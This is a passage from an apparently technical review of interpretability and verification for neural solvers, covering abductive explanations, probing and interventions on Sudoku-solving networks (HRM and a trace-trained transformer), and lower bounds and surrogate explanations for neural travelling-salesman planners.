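A set of features X is an abductive explanation if it fixes the output and no longer does so when any one feature is removed. This condition covers all inputs, including untested ones, so an abductive explanation provides a guarantee for a single prediction, which Palumbo and colleagues' error rates cannot. The explanation does not describe how the network calculates the output.

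Solvers can find abductive explanations with the methods used for minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes). A program writes the network's calculation as logical constraints and adds a constraint that the output be different. These constraints conflict with the full input, and a minimal set of input features that still conflicts with them is an abductive explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which removes features one at a time, much like the deletion algorithm for rotas.

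An abductive explanation is thus an MUS of constraints about the network, but it need not be an MUS of the formula that the network classified. For example, a truth-table network for three variables and four clauses that lacks the neurons for TFT and TTT would still correctly answer "unsatisfiable" to F. The first three clauses of F rule out the other six assignments, so the six remaining neurons stay inactive whatever the fourth clause is. Those three clauses fix the answer, and none can be left out, so they are an abductive explanation. But they do not conflict, because Ana and Carla can work together without breaking any of them. The only MUS of F contains all four clauses.

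A nurse who read the explanation as a list of conflicting rules would be misled and would get bad advice about what to change. Marques-Silva defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that could be changed to alter the output. Changing any one of the first three clauses could alter this network's output, but changing the fourth could not. Yet dropping the fourth rule is enough to make a rota possible.

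The same explanation is useful to an engineer because it exposes the defect. If the clauses that fix an "unsatisfiable" verdict can all be true at once, she can fill the remaining places with copies of them to make a satisfiable formula that the network is certain to get wrong. If the network judged every formula correctly, its abductive explanations for "unsatisfiable" would always be sets of clauses that cannot all be true at once.

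Such explanations are hard to compute for networks of a realistic size. According to Marques-Silva, the first experiments with neural networks date from 2019, and there has been no observable improvement since in computing explanations that cover all inputs. Researchers have instead turned to explanations that hold only within a certain distance of the given input. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to compute explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep image network that exact methods cannot handle. Limiting the distance makes sense for images, whose pixels can become slightly darker, but is less natural for formulas, where a literal is either negated or not.

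In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) made the search faster by fixing some neurons in the state they have on the given input. Their method handles deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not. Its explanations can express relations between features, but they remain large and complex. Marques-Silva points out that programs that compute explanations can contain bugs, so their guarantees also need checking.

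## Two networks that solve Sudoku

Anyone can check a Sudoku answer. The grid must keep the printed digits, and no row, column or box may repeat a digit. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so a grid that passes is the right one. Finding out how a neural network filled in the grid is much harder, and researchers got very different results for two such networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) repeatedly revises a hidden state and returns a finished grid. Probes can recover a good deal of information from that state, but this information seems to have little effect on the answer. The other network is a transformer that writes its solution one digit at a time, and researchers have traced one of its solving steps almost completely.

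### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Guan Wang and colleagues introduced HRM in 2025. It stores two vectors of 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells, one in a low-level state and the other in a high-level state. A small transformer updates the low-level state twice, using the puzzle and both states, and a second transformer then updates the high-level state once. Two such rounds form a segment, after which HRM reads a digit for every cell from the high-level state. Another component decides whether to stop or run one more segment, up to a maximum of 16.

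Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 very hard puzzles from a collection called Sudoku-Extreme, each in about 1,000 rearranged versions. The training program compared HRM's grid with the solution after every segment, but the data contained no solving steps.

To adjust a weight, the program has to calculate how that weight influenced the final state. Following its influence back through every update takes a lot of memory, so HRM's developers followed it only through the last ones. They justified this by assuming that the state comes to rest once HRM has found the solution. If F is one segment, x the puzzle and θ the weights, a resting state z* satisfies z* = F(z*, x; θ). Differentiating gives

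dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J measures how a small change in the state affects the next state. If J is small, the first factor is close to the identity matrix I and can be dropped, which leaves only the effect of the last step. The shortcut therefore relies on a solved puzzle staying solved.

### Mistakes on nearly finished puzzles

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested that assumption. It held on Sudoku-Extreme, where HRM kept the solution once it had reached it. They then gave the same network puzzles with only one row or one cell missing. HRM often found the answer in an early segment and later changed it to a wrong one. It remained stable on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles. Sometimes it got the grid wrong in every segment even when only one digit was missing. This can happen because HRM outputs all 81 cells afresh each time, and nothing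 forces it to copy the printed digits.

HRM's training set contained no easy puzzles. Ren and Liu argue that the shortcut made this a bigger problem, because each segment learned separately to turn a very hard puzzle into a finished grid and had little practice with nearly finished ones. When they added a copy of every training puzzle with some of the missing digits filled in, the failures on very easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. The original score did not reflect the weakness because the test set contained only hard puzzles.

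### Sudden solutions and false resting points

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next, as if HRM were improving its answer gradually. But Ren and Liu found that in individual puzzles the error drops quickly at first and then stays level, often for many segments. After that it either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. The average looks smooth because the sudden fall comes at different times in different puzzles. NeuroSAT's votes also switched abruptly.

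Ren and Liu plotted the path of the high-level state in the two dimensions in which it varied most. Some runs went straight to the solution, while others stayed near one point before jumping to the solution. Some failed runs wandered, and others settled at a state that gave a wrong grid. When a puzzle had both a correct and an incorrect resting point, the state moved towards whichever was nearer.

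They suggest that the false resting points are local minima of a count of rule violations, E. For every row, column and box, each extra copy of a digit adds one to E, so a completed grid is legal exactly when E = 0.

Suppose row 7 should read 4 1 9 7 3 8 6 2 5, and a network has filled in the grid correctly except for swapping the last two digits. The row and the box still contain every digit once, but column 8 now has two 5s and column 9 has two 2s, so E = 2. Putting the 2 back fixes column 8 but leaves two 2s in the row, the box and column 9, so E rises to 3. E falls to 0 only when the 5 is back as well. Every other change to a single cell also raises E, so a program that accepted only improvements would be stuck with two wrong digits.

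In an example Ren and Liu plotted, E rose slightly on the way from the false resting point to the true one, then dropped to zero. They add that it would be premature to say that HRM minimises this count.

Most failed runs also probably never settle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tracked HRM's state on 200 puzzles. The state converged when HRM solved the puzzle (93 cases), but when it failed (107 cases), the states stayed scattered and kept oscillating, which looks more like wandering than being trapped at one point.

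In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller descendant of HRM that uses one network for both kinds of update. They ran two versions on 1,000 hard puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved at least once rose from 59.2 to 87.5 per cent in one version and from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent in the other, so more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs. On the puzzles that remained unsolved, the state was still changing strongly at step 512.

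Their results support the finding that success comes suddenly. In the first version, 99.3 per cent of the late solutions coincided with the largest change in the high-level state up to that point. However, the results weaken the idea that a network without an answer at the usual limit will never find one. Krishna and colleagues did not test longer runs on HRM itself, which may benefit less from them.

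An engineer also could not have predicted the failures from the puzzles' difficulty. Sudoku-Extreme rates each puzzle by how often a symbolic solver has to backtrack. In the first version, the median rating was 20 for the puzzles the network never solved and 27 for those it solved within 16 steps.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning. The word partly fits, since HRM has no apparent strategy for leaving a false resting point. But its guesses are not random, because it always starts from the same state and gives the same answer to the same puzzle.

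### Repair by relabelling and voting

A second attempt by HRM therefore helps only if something about the run changes. Adding noise to HRM's state usually made the state incoherent, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead.

They varied the puzzle by relabelling its digits. If the 2s and 5s are swapped, a person sees the same puzzle, and swapping them back in the solution gives the original answer. But HRM represents the digits by unrelated vectors, so its state takes a different path. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) suggests why this can matter so much. In several kinds of network, the outcome on a hard problem depends so intricately on the starting state that nearby starts can lead to different answers.

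Ren and Liu varied the weights by using ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different times in the second half of training. They discarded runs that did not stop by themselves within the limit and took a majority vote among the others. The table shows the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

| Method | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
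| Vote across checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Vote across relabelled puzzles | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both kinds of variation | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Adding the easier training puzzles raises the score of a single run by 4.9 points and that of a vote across checkpoints by 15.1. Although the checkpoints come from the same training run, they differ in which puzzles they solve, and the last one fails on some that earlier ones solved.

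Voting is an odd choice for Sudoku, because a program could check each run's grid against the rules and the printed digits. It would then find the solution even if only one run had reached it. Voting is more useful for tasks that lack such a check, but it provides weaker evidence than a check would, since copies of one network may share a mistake.

Other researchers have since raised the scores further. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) replaces the vote with the answer from whichever run stops first. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) report that this method scores 97 per cent, and they list two newer methods for related networks that score 98.75 and 99.90 per cent.

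Krishna and colleagues tested another Tiny Recursive Model. All 469 of its wrong answers were full grids that broke the rules, so a check would also have caught every one. The researchers then searched for a legal grid using only the network's four highest-scoring digits for each empty cell, and solved 223 of the failed puzzles. The same search solved all 1,000 puzzles without the network when it could use all nine digits.

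### Information that a probe can read but HRM may not use

Rodrigues and Kang used probes to look for how HRM works inside, which none of these repairs explains. Separate probes for rows, columns and boxes used HRM's state to predict whether each cell's current digit also appeared elsewhere in that row, column or box. They were right about 74 per cent of the time after the first segment and 87 to 88 per cent after the last. Probes that predicted whether the digit was correct reached 82 to 83 per cent.

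They then tested whether HRM used this information. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a cell's vector z. Its weights, scaled to length one, define a direction w, and the information that the probe reads lies along that direction. Rodrigues and Kang removed it with the operation

z ← z − (z·w)w

which leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. If HRM relied on this direction to correct repeated digits, its accuracy should have fallen. The effect was close to zero, and no greater than when they removed random directions.

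HRM depends on its high-level state as a whole. Setting that state to zero in every segment lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8 per cent. In a separate test, replacing it in the last segment with the state from another puzzle lowered the share by 66.7 points and shifted the output towards the other puzzle's constraints.

The probes may have picked the wrong directions, so Rodrigues and Kang trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites HRM's state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features. No feature clearly stood for one type of constraint. The probes for rows, columns and boxes also pointed in nearly the same direction, so they may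 have been detecting a general sign of trouble in a cell rather than three separate rules.

The training shortcut might also have explained why Rodrigues and Kang could not find a small set of important features. They trained a version of HRM without the shortcut, following the influence of the weights through all the updates in a segment. Removing 50 features now caused a drop of nearly 30 points, compared with about 1.5 for a matched version with the shortcut. But it still made no difference whether they removed the most active features or random ones, so the shortcut does not explain the problem.

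These results undercut an audit that relies on probes. Suppose an auditor is investigating a wrong grid, and a probe finds a signal in HRM's saved state for a repeated digit in row 7. She can't infer that HRM detected the error and returned the grid anyway, and she has no basis for advising the engineers to strengthen the signal, because HRM's later calculations may not depend on it. There is also no reason to use the probe as an alarm, since it is wrong about one time in eight, while a few lines of code can find every repeated digit in the finished grid.

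However, Rodrigues and Kang have not shown that HRM ignores the constraints. Removing one direction leaves 511 others, which may carry the same information, and HRM may recover the lost information in a later segment. The auditor would still need an intervention that changes the answer in the way her account predicts.

### A transformer trained on written solutions

Kniazev and Fijalkow found such interventions in a different network (*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer on solving traces, or records of a symbolic solver's work. Each trace lists the printed digits, a marker, and then the solver's placements in order, such as "6 in row 7, column 7".

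The solver first fills all naked singles, cells with only one possible digit left. It then looks for hidden singles, digits with only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. If it finds neither, it guesses a digit in one of the cells with the fewest possible digits. Further markers record where a guess begins and where it fails.

The network learned to predict the next entry in 2.7 million traces, each from a different puzzle. It solved 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new puzzles. This result is not comparable with HRM's 55.0 per cent, because the puzzles came from different collections. HRM's collection, Sudoku-Extreme, contains only puzzles of the highest difficulty. In the other collection, fewer than 1 per cent of the traces had more than 250 entries, so long searches must have been rare.

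Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes at the marker after the printed digits, when the network had read the puzzle but not yet placed any digits. Probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80 per cent of the time, but probes for questions such as "does row 7 contain a 6?" were perfect from the middle layers on. There are 243 such questions, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. From the answers, a solver can work out which digits are possible in each empty cell, namely those missing from its row, column and box.

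In the middle layers, several attention heads each read mainly from one row, column or box, or from a group of three. They lower the scores of digits already there. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average, one head at a time. Illegal placements in the region the head mainly reads then scored 0.9 to 1.7 higher, while those in a comparable region scored slightly lower.

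Next they tested the representation directly. For each of 300 puzzles, they noted the placement that the network ranked first, then altered the network's activations along three directions to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. The top choice changed in 99 per cent of cases. In the middle layers, about three quarters of the new choices were legal placements, so the change had not simply disrupted the network's processing.

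This is far stronger evidence than anyone has for HRM's probe directions, but it has two weaknesses. The same alteration changed the top choice in 95 to 99 per cent of cases even in the first three layers, where, judging by the probes, the representation has not yet formed. Kniazev and Fijalkow also don't report a comparison with random directions, and HRM's probe directions did no better than chance in that test.

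Their evidence about naked singles is more specific. In the last layer they found 91 neurons that each become active when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

In the earlier example row, 4 1 9 7 3 8 _ 2 5, the middle layers lower the scores of the eight digits already present, which leaves 6 with the highest score in the open cell. The neuron for that cell then raises the scores of all nine digits there by about 3, so 6 keeps its lead and also overtakes placements in other cells. The neuron therefore selects the cell after the earlier layers have selected the digit. For naked singles in general, the correct digit already had the highest score in its cell 98.8 per cent of the time before these neurons acted.

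To confirm this, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards with two naked singles. On each board, the network was about to fill one of the two cells, and they set that cell's neuron to its average activity. The probability of that placement fell by 59 percentage points, while the score of the other naked single rose slightly.

### The solving steps that remain unexplained

Kniazev and Fijalkow explain only one of the solver's three kinds of step, so they go too far in saying that their tools can recover an "end-to-end algorithmic account" of how a transformer solves such a problem.

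To find a hidden single, the network has to count the cells that could hold a given digit, rather than the digits that could go in a given cell, as it does for a naked single. The second explanation given earlier for the 6 in row 7 relied on a hidden single, because only one cell in the bottom right box could hold a 6. This would be true even if several digits were still possible in that cell. The network presumably uses the same representation of rows, columns and boxes for both calculations, but nobody has identified the neurons that do the counting for hidden singles.

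Guessing and backtracking are also unexplained. To solve the hardest puzzles, the network must choose a cell with few possibilities, recognise a contradiction, and return to the board as it was before the failed guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not analyse the 2.5 per cent of grids that the network got wrong or explain how the attention heads select the positions they read from.

An auditor can still search the written trace for the first placement that broke a rule, or the first that the network did not mark as a guess even though the board did not force it. HRM provides no comparable trace. Unlike a constraint solver's step-wise explanation, the written trace gives no reasons for its placements, but a program could supply valid ones. Whether the network relied on those reasons is known only for naked singles, and even then only on average.

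### Why the two networks might differ

The training data may explain the difference between the two networks. To predict the next entry in a trace, the transformer has to work out which placements are possible at that moment, so training rewards it at every step for keeping track of rows, columns and boxes. HRM's training rewards only the right final grid, however the network reaches it. The transformer was also trained on 2.7 million different puzzles, whereas HRM was trained on rearrangements of 1,000.

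How the networks store their work may also matter. The transformer writes down each placement and can read it later, while HRM has to keep the printed digits, its current grid and any intermediate results in the same vectors. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that sharing vectors in this way may favour a dense mixture over separate features. Each of the transformer's eight layers also has its own weights, so a layer can specialise in one task, whereas HRM uses the same weights in every segment.

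HRM's division into two states is a less likely cause of its accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang trained a recurrent transformer with a single state on the same data, and it solved 51.4 per cent of their test puzzles, slightly more than HRM. The Tiny Recursive Model lost 15.5 points when its developer merged its two states in a simple way. But Glass and colleagues beat the two-state model by 3.8 points with a single-state version in which some parts of the state change more slowly than others.

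A network that repeatedly revises its answer can also have readable structure. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a relative of HRM that uses the same transformer for both states. Its high-level state always decoded to a full grid, while its low-level state left some cells blank, and the blanks moved from step to step. Each cell drew more on the other cells in its row, column and box during low-level updates than during high-level ones. In the deeper layers, low-level updates drew especially on cells whose digits broke a rule. Shen and colleagues restricted attention while the network ran and showed that access to cells in the same row, column and box helps it solve puzzles. The two networks may therefore differ less than HRM's probe results suggest.

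Differences between the experiments may also explain some of the contrast. Rodrigues and Kang's constraint probes looked for broken rules, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow's looked for the digits present in each row, column and box. Nobody has reported probing HRM for those digits. In their interventions, Rodrigues and Kang removed a direction and measured the final grid, which HRM had up to 16 segments to correct. Kniazev and Fijalkow moved the activations towards a specific false description and looked only at the next placement. A board often allows several good placements, so the top choice can change without harming the solution.

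Researchers would have to vary one thing at a time to separate these causes. They could train a recurrent network like HRM on solving traces and apply the same probes and interventions to both. The opposite experiment, training a transformer without recurrence only on finished grids, is less promising. Rodrigues and Kang trained one, and it never solved more than 0.4 per cent of the test puzzles, which leaves almost no correct solutions to explain.

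## Neural route planners, where a valid answer may still be poor

A Sudoku grid that follows the rules is the right answer, but a delivery route that reaches every customer may still be far longer than necessary. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour, a route that visits every city exactly once and returns to its start. A program can check that a tour is valid by checking off each city. To judge its quality, we have to compare it with the shortest tour, whose length we usually don't know.

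A lower bound can stand in for that length. Suppose a planner returns a tour of 105 km, and someone has proved that every tour is at least 100 km long. The shortest tour then measures between 100 and 105 km, so the planner's tour is at most 5 per cent longer than the optimum:

(105 − 100)/100 = 0.05

The planner's tour may even be the shortest, because a gap can come from a weak bound as well as from a poor tour.

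### How a solver proves a lower bound

A depot might sit in the middle of a square town, with a customer at each corner. Each customer is 5 km from the depot, 7 km from each neighbouring customer and 10 km from the one diagonally opposite. A van that starts at the depot, visits the customers in order around the square and returns covers 5 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 5 = 31 km.

We can prove that no tour is shorter by drawing a circle of radius 3.5 km around each customer and one of radius 1.5 km around the depot. No two radii add up to more than the distance between their centres, so the circles do not overlap. Every tour must enter each of the five circles, reach its centre and leave again, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii, which is 2 × (4 × 3.5 + 1.5) = 31 km.

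The five radii are a dual solution, which is called "feasible" because they satisfy the condition for every pair of places. A checker needs to test ten pairs and add five numbers, whether the radii came from a solver, a neural network or a guess. Badly chosen radii that pass the test still give a valid lower bound, but it is too low to be useful.

Radii that fail the test can still yield a valid bound. If the customers' circles had a radius of 4 km, twice the sum of the radii would be 35 km. But the circles would overlap by 1 km on each of the four sides of the square and by 0.5 km on each of the four roads to the depot. A tour uses each road at most once, so subtracting all the overlaps, 6 km in total, gives a valid bound of 29 km. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) repairs solver output in this way because rounding errors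 could otherwise make a bound false.

Circles alone rarely close the gap on a large problem. Exact solvers such as Concorde therefore add more rules that every tour obeys. For example, at least two of a tour's roads must connect any group of cities to the rest. Each rule gets its own number in the dual solution, and adding rules can raise the bound. If a gap remains, the solver splits the tours into sets and bounds each set separately, as described in the first section.

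Proving that a tour is optimal can take far longer than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes a shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH took less than an hour to produce a tour only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and he had the optimal one a day later. The proof that it was optimal, finished in 2025, took about two more months and roughly 44 years of processor time.

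Checking such a proof takes much less computing time. For the 85,900-city tour from the first section, the original computation took more than 136 processor years, while Applegate and colleagues' checker needed 569 hours and a 32-megabyte file. Almost all of that time was spent confirming that 826 unusual rules hold for every tour, and checking the final bounds took 70 seconds.

### Bounds from a neural network

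A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1970 suits neural networks especially well, because it turns any list of numbers into a valid lower bound on tour length. The method sets one customer aside and connects the other four places using the least road, which here means three roads from the depot totalling 15 km. It then adds the two shortest roads from the customer set aside, 5 and 7 km. The resulting network is called a 1-tree, and this one, at 27 km, is the shortest possible. Every tour is also a 1-tree, so no tour can be shorter than 27 km.

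This 1-tree uses four roads at the depot, whereas a tour uses two. To discourage that, we can add 2 km to the length of every road at the depot. Every tour becomes exactly 4 km longer, so the shortest tour stays the same. The shortest 1-tree is now 35 km long, and subtracting the 4 km gives a lower bound of 31 km, which equals the original length of the shortest tour. A poor choice, such as adding 10 km to each road, would give a bound of 23 km, which is weak but still true.

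Parjadis, Cappart and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained a network to propose a surcharge for each city. Training needs no solved examples. If the 1-tree uses more than two roads at a city, a higher surcharge there raises the bound, and if it uses only one, a lower surcharge does. The training program adjusts the network's weights to move the surcharges in these directions.

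Parjadis and colleagues then gave the network's surcharges to an exact solver as a starting point. On 50 problems with 100 randomly placed cities, the solver proved optimality within half an hour for 46, compared with 41 without this starting point. With 200 cities it finished none, but the average remaining gap fell from 1.82 to 0.59 per cent. On problems that other researchers had designed to be hard, the gap barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31 per cent.

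*DualCert* (Song, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to choose the surcharges and to guide the search for a tour. A separate program recomputes each lower bound from the original distances before reporting it. On 1,000 problems with 1,000 cities each, the tours were on average 0.057 per cent longer than reference tours from LKH and 0.89 per cent longer than the verified bounds. Finding them took under ten seconds per problem.

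DualCert saves time by computing its bounds on a small selection of promising roads. Each bound therefore proves only that no tour within that selection is shorter than the bound, and the best tour might use a road outside it. For this reason, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the 0.89 per cent is not a true optimality gap. A user who needs the full guarantee could keep the network's surcharges and compute the 1-tree from all 499,500 roads, though the bound might drop.

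Their results also show that a weak bound can make a good tour look bad. When the cities were clustered, the gap between tour and bound grew to 3.1 per cent, even though the tours were slightly shorter than LKH's.

Researchers have extended the approach to other problems. *Learned Pairwise Deep Dual-Optimal Inequalities for Stabilizing Column Generation* (2026) uses predictions to speed up the calculation of bounds for fleets of vehicles. The predictions can weaken a bound but cannot make it false. Even with a further step to restore the bounds to their usual strength, the method saved 54.8 per cent of the computing time in one set of tests and 83.1 per cent in another. In *Neural Dual Bounds*, Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) compute limits on how probable the most likely explanation of some evidence can be. They prove that these limits hold even if the network is untrained or its output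 is malicious.

### Building a tour city by city

Most neural planners return only a tour. Three well-studied ones are the Attention Model (AM), POMO and LEHD. Each converts the cities' coordinates into vectors and uses attention to mix in information about the other cities. Given the current city and the starting city, it then scores every unvisited city as the next stop. The program moves to the city with the highest score, repeats this until every city has been visited, and returns to the start. Because it scores only unvisited cities, the tour is always valid, but the procedure doesn't limit the tour's length.

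AM and POMO learned by trial and error, with higher rewards for shorter tours. They do most of their processing once, before they start building a tour. LEHD learned from solved examples and does most of its processing again at each step, using only the cities still relevant to the rest of the tour.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the planners' tours with Concorde's. All three planners had trained on problems with 100 evenly scattered cities. The table gives the average excess length, in per cent, when each planner builds a single tour.

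| Test problems | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities | 4.35 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 200 cities | 8.18 | 4.22 | 0.88 |
| 500 cities | 20.95 | 34.01 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 cities | 34.82 | 51.84 | 3.21 |
| 1,000 cities in clusters | 75.53 | 66.42 | 9.58 |

POMO normally builds many tours from different starting cities and keeps the best, which would improve its figures. Even so, testing it only on 100 stops would not show a company how badly it does on 1,000.

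Some poor tours are easy to recognise. If distances are measured in straight lines, a tour that crosses itself cannot be optimal, because replacing the two crossing roads with two that don't cross makes it shorter. POMO's tours of 1,000 evenly scattered cities crossed themselves 156 times on average. AM's tours crossed themselves only 12 times but were still 35 per cent too long, so having few crossings is weak evidence that a tour is good.

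### What the planners represent and use

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, trained probes to predict the distance between the current city and an unvisited one. A linear probe could not predict this distance from the planners' initial vectors. From the processed vectors, it explained 94 per cent of the variation in distance for LEHD, 25 per cent for AM and 20 per cent for POMO. A more flexible probe, which could also use products of the numbers in the vectors, explained 93 per cent for AM and 79 per cent for POMO. However, it explained 71 per cent even from AM's initial vectors, so it was evidently doing much of the calculation itself.

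Another probe tested whether the planners' internal vectors distinguish the next city on an optimal tour from a nearby city that would be the wrong choice. Its score, the chance of ranking a right choice above a wrong one, was 0.49 on the initial vectors, which is about chance. It rose to 0.76 for AM and POMO and 0.86 for LEHD. The planners therefore represent more than distance, but as with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a successful probe does not establish that they use the information.

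In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) looked for meaningful features without deciding in advance what they should be. They trained a planner similar to AM, recorded its activations on 100,000 problems, and trained a sparse autoencoder on those activations. The same tool had revealed no clear features in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

Narad and colleagues plotted where each feature was active. Some features marked cities on the outer edge of the map, while others marked dense clusters or the two sides of a dividing line. It makes sense for a route planner to represent these things. But they chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable its features looked, and they did not test whether changing a feature changes the tour. They describe the analysis as primarily correlational.

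Askari and colleagues ran such tests, first training probes to predict which city a planner would visit several moves later. For LEHD, the probe predicted the city two moves ahead correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and some information remained up to four or five moves ahead. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the next move.

To test whether LEHD uses this information, the researchers took the two next cities it ranked highest, say Ash and Birch, and let it continue from Birch, its second choice, to see its route. They then returned to the original decision and altered the vectors of the cities two to five moves along that route, in the directions the probes had identified, leaving the vectors of Ash and Birch unchanged. This shifted LEHD's preference towards Birch. Altering the vectors in random directions, or altering those of cities much further along the route, had no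 such effect.

This experiment gives better evidence than a probe alone, and its result passes the comparison with random directions that the Sudoku network's probes failed. LEHD apparently chooses a city partly based on where it predicts the route will go next. The experiment does not show that the predicted route is good.

POMO seems to follow a much more rigid pattern. It sweeps clockwise around the starting city while moving back and forth between the edge of the map and its interior. Askari and colleagues replaced the starting city's vector with that of a visited city, in effect giving the planner a different end point for its tour. When the new end point lay in roughly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse order, while POMO's order hardly changed.

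The rigid sweep helps explain why POMO does badly on clustered cities, where it keeps jumping between clusters. When Askari and colleagues retrained it on clustered problems, it did more of its back-and-forth movement within a cluster before leaving. Its average excess on 1,000 clustered cities fell from 66 to 37 per cent.

### Imitating a planner with readable rules

An alternative to looking inside a planner is to build a surrogate, a readable program that makes the same choices. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a bank of short programs. Each program scores the possible next cities by a rule, such as preferring isolated cities that would require a long detour if visited later. A small neural network, called the router, sets each program's weight at each step.

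Training compares the surrogate's choices with the planner's and updates the router's weights in the usual way. The language model rewrites the programs that contributed most to wrong choices and adds programs for situations that no existing program handles. The training procedure also removes redundant programs.

On problems with 100 cities, the surrogate made the same choice as the planner POMO 94.1 per cent of the time, and a decision tree did so 84.7 per cent of the time. These figures are less impressive given that always going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83 per cent of the choices in good tours. On problems where vehicles have limited capacity, the surrogate agreed with the planner 86.5 per cent of the time.

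With 94.1 per cent agreement, the surrogate and POMO still make about six different choices in a tour of 100 cities, and each can change the rest of the tour. When each planner built one tour per problem, the surrogate's tours were 3.8 per cent longer than POMO's. When each tried many starting cities and kept its best tour, the difference was only 0.07 per cent. Two planners can therefore produce almost equally good tours while making different decisions.

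Duan and colleagues also tested whether the rules describe the original planners. They moved cities so that a particular one should be less attractive under a rule, for instance because it was less isolated. On average, the original planner's preference for that city also fell, but in 16 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the rule, it did not.

The surrogate matches POMO least closely where an operator would most need an explanation. On problems with 500 cities, the surrogate's tours were 14.6 per cent shorter than POMO's. An operator who used the surrogate to explain a bad route from POMO would therefore often get the reasons for a different, better route.

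The readable rules are more useful for repairs. When the cities lay in a narrow diagonal band, the original planner's tours were 38 per cent too long and the surrogate's were 24 per cent too long. Duan and colleagues read the surrogate's programs and saw that the routes left no cities for the return journey. They added rules for going out along one side of the band and back along the other, which cut the surrogate's excess to 7 per cent. Adding a similar rule to the original planner, as a bonus on its scores, cut its excess only to 37 per cent.

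### Rudin and London on explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin anticipated the problem with surrogates in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation could replace the original model if it matched it perfectly, and is otherwise wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes the model in the other 10 per cent, and a user may not know which cases those are.

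Rudin therefore recommends using models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions. She rejects the common assumption that this must reduce accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features. Duan and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for her view. They cut the surrogate for POMO down to eight programs with 51 statements in total, and its best tours were only 0.58 per cent longer than the original's. However, the router is still an opaque neural network, so even this version is not the fully interpretable model Rudin recommends.

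The philosopher Alex John London argues instead, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience showed that it did. Plausible explanations, however, have often misled doctors. London wants systems verified for the specific task people will use them for.

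The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rudin objects to trusting an explanation that may be false, and London objects to demanding one when there is good evidence that the system is reliable. They do disagree about whether an opaque model with an excellent record is acceptable when the stakes are high. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system and make better decisions with it. The repair of the diagonal-band tours is a similar case in routing.

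### One bad route

Suppose a driver complains about a 130 km route, and the operator has a proved lower bound of 100 km. Given only that bound, the route could still be optimal. The operator then runs LKH, which finds a 104 km tour through the same stops. The original route was therefore at least 26 km too long, and the operator can find the detours by comparing the two maps, without knowing how the planner works.

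If she also wants to know why the planner made the detour, Rudin's argument implies that she should check a surrogate's explanation before trusting it. She can first run the surrogate on the same partial route. If it chooses a different city, its rules do not explain the planner's choice. If it chooses the same city, its rules are a hypothesis, which she can test by moving a stop and checking whether the planner responds as they predict. If bad routes could do serious harm, such as by delaying ambulances, Rudin would have her replace the planner.

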